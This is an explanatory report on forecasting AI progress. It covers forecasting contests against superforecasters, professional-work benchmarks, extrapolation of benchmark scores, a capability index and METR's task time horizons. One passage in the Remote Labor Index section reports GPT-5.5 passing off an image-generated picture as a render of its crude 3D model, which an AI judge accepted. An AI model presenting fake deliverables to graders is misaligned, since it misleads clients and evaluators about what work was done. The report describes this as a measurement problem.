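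In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A forecaster who always gave 72% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.08, and one who always gave 68% would score about 0.10. Models had already overtaken the median public forecast, which had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. In a later update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the gap between superforecasters and the best model was 0.017, which would take about a year to close at the current rate.

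The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the best of them, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 41% of the time. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

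ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about series of numbers, such as share prices and economic statistics, and favour a machine that can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and often concern one-off events with less data to go on. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

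Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that so many systems take the test that one could eventually exceed the human score by luck.

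Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, identifies a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already reflects many people's judgement, so a system could do well by copying it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% threshold even if all of them were exactly as good as it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Parity on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market. That is a high standard, but meeting it is weak evidence of independent judgement.

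Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of an old baseline because people and AI bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. In the spring tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. The organizers hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them, and chose the bot team by its results on other questions so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the selection.

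For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

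| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far from statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be slightly worse or slightly better than the Pros. Even a six-point gap would be much smaller than the Pros' lead a year earlier.

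The choice of bots matters more than the remaining gap. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so a typical bot is still well behind. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human Pros took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in spring.

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. In July, Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people had taken the top two places in the latest Cup and an AI system had come third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the next Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the company behind the bot that came third in spring, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

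By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that the best specialized systems equal top human forecasters, but not yet that they beat them. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. AI is also faster and cheaper than a team of superforecasters, which can take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. Researchers do not yet know how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because the condition often never comes true.

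### Professional work

Results vary far more across tests of professional work than across tests of forecasting. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by experienced professionals. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, these graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

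On the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI's work with a professional's, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the 240 projects, which came from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

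GPT-5.2 scored so differently on the two tests mainly because they contain different work. The settings also differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects end in a 3D model, a video or a sound file, so the AI has to operate specialized software and check the result by eye or ear. Project length is a less likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

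Results on the index have improved quickly from a low start. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 38. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some press reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1% because, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains, the evaluators had scored only 218 projects by then.

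Better models account for only part of the rise, because the researchers also improved the setup. They gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. They also raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. But the July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what AI can do in December 2026.

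At these prices, a client who relied on AI alone might save nothing. If every Fable 5 attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

That checking is itself difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on older models, for which it then gave about the same rate as human evaluators, and applied it to two newer ones:

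| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models mostly correctly but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. One architecture project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, supposedly showing its 3D model but actually made with an image generator. The 3D model itself was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. A benchmark that relies on an AI judge may therefore exaggerate progress just as models become good enough to produce convincing fakes.

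Automatic tests can exaggerate progress in software too, even though programming is one of AI's strongest domains. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of real problems that users reported in open-source programs, and a model succeeds if its change to the code passes a set of tests. METR, a research group that measures AI's abilities, showed changes that had passed to maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such a program. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, after adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written changes. If the same share applied to a model that scores 80% on the benchmark, only about 40% of its changes would be usable as they stand.

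The drop was larger in an earlier and smaller METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's reviewers judged the work as a whole and found none that a project could accept without further changes. The code often worked as intended but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was hard to read.

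Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the current rejection rate may well be lower. The models also had only one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, and an AI agent could do the same at little cost. But each round of comments takes the maintainer's time, and a project that receives hundreds of AI-written changes may not have enough people to review them.

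## Extending benchmark scores into the future

The simplest way to forecast when AI will match people is to plot benchmark scores against the models' release dates, fit a curve, and extend it until it crosses the human baseline. Forecasters usually keep only record scores, because they want to know when the first model will reach the baseline. The method assumes only that scores will keep rising along the same curve, so it needs no theory of why AI improves. The forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks and which scores they include.

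### Straight lines and logistic curves

Extending a benchmark's past scores in a straight line eventually predicts a score above 100%, which is impossible. If the best score rose from 20% to 50% in a year, a straight line would put it at 80% a year later and 110% the year after that. The line usually goes wrong well before it reaches 100%, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. The score rises slowly while models can solve only the few easiest questions, fastest when they reach the difficulty of the typical question, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

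A logistic curve has this shape. It rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a maximum. If *p* is the score as a fraction and *t* is time in years, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

where *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed. Forecasters straighten the curve with the logit transform:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% means odds of 1 and a logit of 0, a score of 90% means odds of 9 and a logit of 2.2, and a score of 99% means odds of 99 and a logit of 4.6. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year, so the logits lie on a straight line. The forecast then takes four steps:

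1. Convert each record score to a logit.
2. Fit a straight line to the logits.
3. Extend the line to the date in question.
4. Convert the logit on that date back to a score.

The forecaster estimates when AI will match people by converting the human baseline to a logit and finding the date when the trend line reaches it.

Gains that look very different in percentage points can be almost equal in logits. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.7 logits, and a rise from 10% to 20% is 0.8. Todd gives this as one reason for making forecasts in 2025 that proved too low, since it is easy to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as no bigger than a rise from 10% to 12%.

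The curve can start above 0% and level off below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A forecaster who knows these limits can build them into the curve, but often nobody knows them until later.

### The FrontierMath example

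FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark from the MIT competition, is a good test case because the best score on it rose through almost the whole range in under two years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can reason and run code before submitting an answer, which a program checks.

The best score was 2.0% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster with only these two scores might want to predict the best score at the end of September 2026, 1.75 years after the first score.

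A straight line rises by 38.7 points a year, so it gives a score of 2 + 1.75 × 38.7, or about 70%, for September 2026. For the logistic curve, the two scores become logits of −3.89 and −0.38, a rise of about 3.52 a year. The logit in September 2026 is then −3.89 + 1.75 × 3.52 = 2.27, which converts to a score of about 91%. Todd reports that the best score by September was 94%.

The logistic curve's apparent success depends on the starting score, and the forecaster could reasonably have chosen a different one. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to 24%. Starting from 24%, the logit rises by only 0.78 a year, and the same method gives a forecast of about 55%.

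| Score at end of 2024 | Curve | Forecast for end of September 2026 | Date when curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | straight line | 70% | April 2027 |
| 2% | logistic | 91% | September 2026 |
| 24% | straight line | 53% | December 2028 |
| 24% | logistic | 55% | April 2029 |

With the logistic curve, changing the start point shifts the predicted date for reaching 90% by more than two and a half years. When the forecast starts from 24%, the choice of curve hardly affects the September prediction, because a logistic curve is nearly straight around its middle.

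Both start points are defensible, but neither was measured under the same conditions as the final score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI tested o3 itself, on 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI later used. OpenAI may also have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. In November 2025, Epoch AI changed its own conditions by letting models use ten times as much text per problem, after noticing that they increasingly reached the old limit. The rise from 2% to 40.7% therefore reflects both better models and more generous conditions, while the rise from 24% compares OpenAI's own test with Epoch AI's.

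The 2% is also fragile, since it represents only about six problems out of 300. The logistic forecast would have been 94% if the best model had solved three fewer and 88% if it had solved three more. Logits magnify small differences near zero, so luck on a few problems can change the curve's slope.

The first three scores come from the original version of the benchmark, and the 94% almost certainly comes from a corrected version that Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of all problems. All four scores appear to cover the base set, Tiers 1–3, and not the harder Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. Scores rose across the board, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87%, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

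Probably no model could have scored 94% on the original version, because a correct solution to a flawed problem often counted as wrong. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that AI models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would not get past 70% however often they tried. If all the flawed problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 57%. A logistic curve that levels off at 57% and passes through the same two points, 2% and 40.7%, gives 56% for September 2026 instead of 91%.

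Under the same assumption, 56% on the original version corresponds to about 98% on the sound problems alone. The forecast of 91% was therefore too high for the version it was based on and possibly too low for the version used to check it, so it came close to 94% partly by luck. Other benchmarks have flaws too. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported reviews of eight others in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI graded one as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

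The example also shows why two points are too few. A straight line or a standard logistic curve fits any two scores perfectly, so a forecaster can't tell from the fit whether the curve is wrong or how uncertain it is. With ten or more record scores, a forecaster can check whether the logits lie on a line, and can drop the first or last score to see how far the forecast moves. A careful forecaster in January 2026 would have tried both start points and reported a range from 55% to 91%, which would still have missed the actual score.

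### Linking old and new benchmarks

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which makes long trends hard to measure on any single benchmark. Researchers cannot simply join the scores from an old benchmark to those from a new one, because 60% on one can take much more skill than 60% on the other. A capability index addresses both problems by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method that Ho and colleagues describe.

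The method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The more similar the questions are in difficulty, the more steeply scores rise with capability. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a small range of capability.

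Two models that have no benchmark in common can be compared if a third model has been tested on both of their benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model, released between them, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard benchmark's, because logits of 2 and −2 correspond to 88% and 12%. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one. By the same formula, the new model should score about 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model about 2% on the hard one.

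Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those provide few links. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only the gaps between values matter, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

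The formula fits existing scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation between models on average, and 71% on those with more than 25. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the percentages don't show how well it predicts future ones.

### The trend and its acceleration

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the scores could have followed any trend over time. When Ho and colleagues plotted the record-setting models by date, they found a roughly steady rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

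If the trend continues, the best model will reach about 4.4 units in October 2028. Its lead over GPT-5 would be about twice GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 4.1 to 4.8. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive because it ignores the causes of progress. Slower growth in computing power could flatten the trend, or AI could speed up AI research and steepen it.

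To test the method, the researchers repeated it with only the data available at the start of September 2024. They chose this date as a hard case because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared that month and set every later record. The line slightly underestimated the following year's models. The test shows how an extrapolation can fail when developers find a new way to improve models.

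Ho and colleagues then allowed the line to change slope once. The best fit put the change in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. This alone is modest evidence of acceleration, because the increase falls just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold, and in simulated data without any acceleration, their method wrongly detected it 38% of the time on average.

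Later evidence mostly supports an acceleration. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method but a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 points. On this scale, Epoch AI found that progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, progress also sped up by 40% in October 2024 on a separate METR measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

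Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026 and found a steady trend, with no acceleration, on one of them. That measure was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, so the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work they train for. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

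In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the index scores of record-setting reasoning models and record-setting non-reasoning models. Scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The line for reasoning models was already about 5 points higher when the first of them appeared, so scores made a one-off jump as well as rising faster.

| Model | Release date | Index | 90% confidence interval |
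|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The data for the reasoning line end with Claude Fable 5's record in June. The line gave just under 166 for mid-September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index that month with 166. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top places. The line gives about 169 for early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

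Three more years at the current pace would take the index from 169 to about 212 by the end of 2029. At the older pace of 6 points a year, it would reach only about 188. The difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends largely on whether the pace since 2024 will last, which the trend line can't show.

### From the index to a human baseline

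Unlike a benchmark, the index has no human baseline. Researchers could in principle place people on it, since its formula converts any benchmark score into a capability level. But where people landed would depend on the benchmark used, because questions that are hard for models are often easy for people, as on *Humanity's First Exam*.

To forecast a particular domain, a forecaster therefore has to convert the index back into a score on a benchmark that has a human baseline. Suppose lawyers average 85% on a contract review test. Suppose also that, in Ho and colleagues' units, the test has a difficulty of 4.0 and a slope of 4, and the best model has a capability of 3.4 and gains 0.6 a year.

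| Years from now | Best model's capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 92% |

The best model would match the lawyers after about 21 months, much sooner than one might expect from its current score of 8%. This approach is especially useful for a new benchmark with too few results to show a trend. It works only if progress in the domain follows the general trend. Where it doesn't, Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating the benchmark's own scores.

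### Objections to benchmark trends

The most common objection is that benchmarks saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. An index can still track progress if researchers add harder benchmarks and test some of the same models on the old and new ones. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems that nobody had solved by August. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

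Harder benchmarks are a partial solution. Most models score near zero on a new one, which makes its difficulty hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest. Good replacements are also getting harder to design. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May that new reasoning benchmarks can no longer combine four features: they use only text, take little time, are easy to grade, and contain tasks that human experts still do better than AI. The index is already less precise at the top. The confidence interval is about 3 points wide for o1 and more than 6 for Claude Fable 5, although this is partly because Fable 5 is further from the two models that fix the scale.

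Leaked test questions, which researchers call contamination, are a second problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. A published benchmark tends to leak more as it ages, because people discuss its questions online, which makes progress look faster than it is. A leak that raised every model's logit by the same amount would leave the slope of the trend unchanged. Sarma and colleagues describe several defences, including secret test sets, new questions every month, and programs that generate questions during the test.

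FrontierMath keeps almost all its problems secret, but OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of them. Epoch AI withheld others from OpenAI, so comparing scores on the two groups is a way to check for leaks. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it didn't (50%). If the model had memorized answers, it should have done better on the first group. The result therefore gives no sign of a leak, although with so few problems, the withheld ones may have been easier.

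Companies can also tune their models to a benchmark without seeing its questions, by training on similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a new model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Scores can then rise faster than ability at ordinary programming. Tuning has limits, though. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025. By the end of the year, the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, and other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% are flawed.

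Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of tuning to any one of them. Tuning can also show up as a score much higher than the model's other results predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index offers less protection if companies tune for most of the popular benchmarks at once.

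Tests that developers haven't trained for can show whether this has happened. In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate its jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on Epoch AI's tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees. A record index score therefore doesn't establish that a model can do a particular job at a human level. The index's trend could still be right, since a model can improve quickly and still fall short of Epoch AI's standard.

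The biggest weakness of an index for forecasting particular domains is that it averages over them. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one that uses only software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but led in software engineering with 167. At 14 points a year, the 3-point gap between the two models in software equals two or three months of progress. An index can hide larger gaps entirely if it contains few benchmarks from a domain, and Ho and colleagues say that theirs probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. For example, the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggled to learn from experience on a benchmark that uses a complex board game.

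Separate indexes for each domain solve this problem where enough benchmarks exist. Mathematics and software engineering have many, each with results for dozens of models. Very few benchmarks test how well models judge research proposals, and recent models scored near chance on one of them. With no upward trend to extend, a forecaster has to guess whether progress in other domains will eventually carry over.

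## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

A capability index shows which of two models is better, but its units mean nothing outside the index. METR uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated chance of success, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have since shared METR's graph of it widely, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and the AI Futures Project uses horizons as an input to its forecasts. Horizons suit forecasting because, unlike benchmark scores, they have no maximum, so a forecaster can extend the trend for years without reaching an impossible value.

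### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's version 1.1 test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, it is 2 hours.
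2. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use a computer, attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80%.
5. METR repeats this for many models, plots the horizons of the record-setters against their release dates, and fits an exponential trend.

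The curve in step 3 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is 0 and *p* is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.6:

| Time a human expert needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
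| 1 hour | 70% |
| 2 hours | 60% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

This invented agent's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon. Real agents can have gaps this large. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it found a 50% horizon of almost five hours and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The formula would put the invented agent's 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, but the curve is unreliable so far from its middle. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

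The trend in step 5 is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

ln *h* = *a* + *bd*

where *d* is the release date. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double, is ln 2 divided by *b*.

### Horizons and doubling times so far

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The later estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

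| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

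How fast the horizon doubles depends on the period and on the version of the test:

| Period | Doubling time, original test | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two versions of the test agree on the whole record partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and reused their original horizons. For the period since 2023, the new test shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, although the models hadn't changed. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15. The new mix lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers the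 new test better overall, but has no strict rule for which tasks belong in it.

Doubling times over short periods are even less stable, since each rests on a few record-setting models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A few months later, METR found much shorter doubling times of 89 or 109 days for the same two years.

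In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its own regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected estimates at about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2.

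In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Locating a 50% horizon requires many tasks that the model fails. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and strong models solve many of them. The fitted curve then reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, where a few successes or a small change in the formula can move the horizon by many hours.

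METR has since built a harder test. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

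### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues used a month of work as a milestone. They predicted in March 2025 that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people that long. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 means multiplying the horizon by 13.9, which takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from the model's release on 5 February 2026, the date depends on the doubling time:

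| Doubling time | Days for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 745 | February 2028 | 11 working months |
| 130 days | 494 | June 2027 | 12 working years |
| 89 days | 338 | January 2027 | 400 working years |

All three dates fall before 2030, so the prediction of month-long tasks holds even if the estimated doubling time is far off. The values in the last column are much more sensitive to that estimate, because small differences in an exponential trend grow quickly, and a task that takes one person 400 years is hardly a meaningful unit.

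The projected date also depends on the starting point. With a doubling time of 130 days, starting from the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval moves the date from June to November 2027, and starting from the high end moves it to July 2026, which has already passed. METR's old test can't be used to check whether that happened. By December 2026, the 196-day trend gives a horizon of about 35 hours and the 130-day trend gives about 60, both far above the 16-hour limit.

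Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the milestone further. If the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, it will reach a working month 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. At 130 days per doubling, that would happen in August 2028.

Unlike a benchmark with a human baseline, the horizon has no set threshold for human-level performance, so a forecaster must judge what length of task would be enough. A month is a reasonable choice for software because a programmer who can finish a month-long project alone can do most of the job.

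### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often think it means that an agent can work on its own for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write and test it in stages.

The agent's chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the tasks GPT-5 always completes if they knew which ones those were, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

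The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem and the programmer has to remember what has already failed. Many short tasks don't count as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand agents could each take one.

The most important limit for forecasting is that a horizon applies only to the domain in which it was measured. In July 2025, METR published a follow-up study comparing several domains, using existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times. Horizons were around an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on benchmarks that require an agent to operate ordinary software by looking at the screen. Horizons had grown exponentially in other domains too. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work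 to range over several orders of magnitude.

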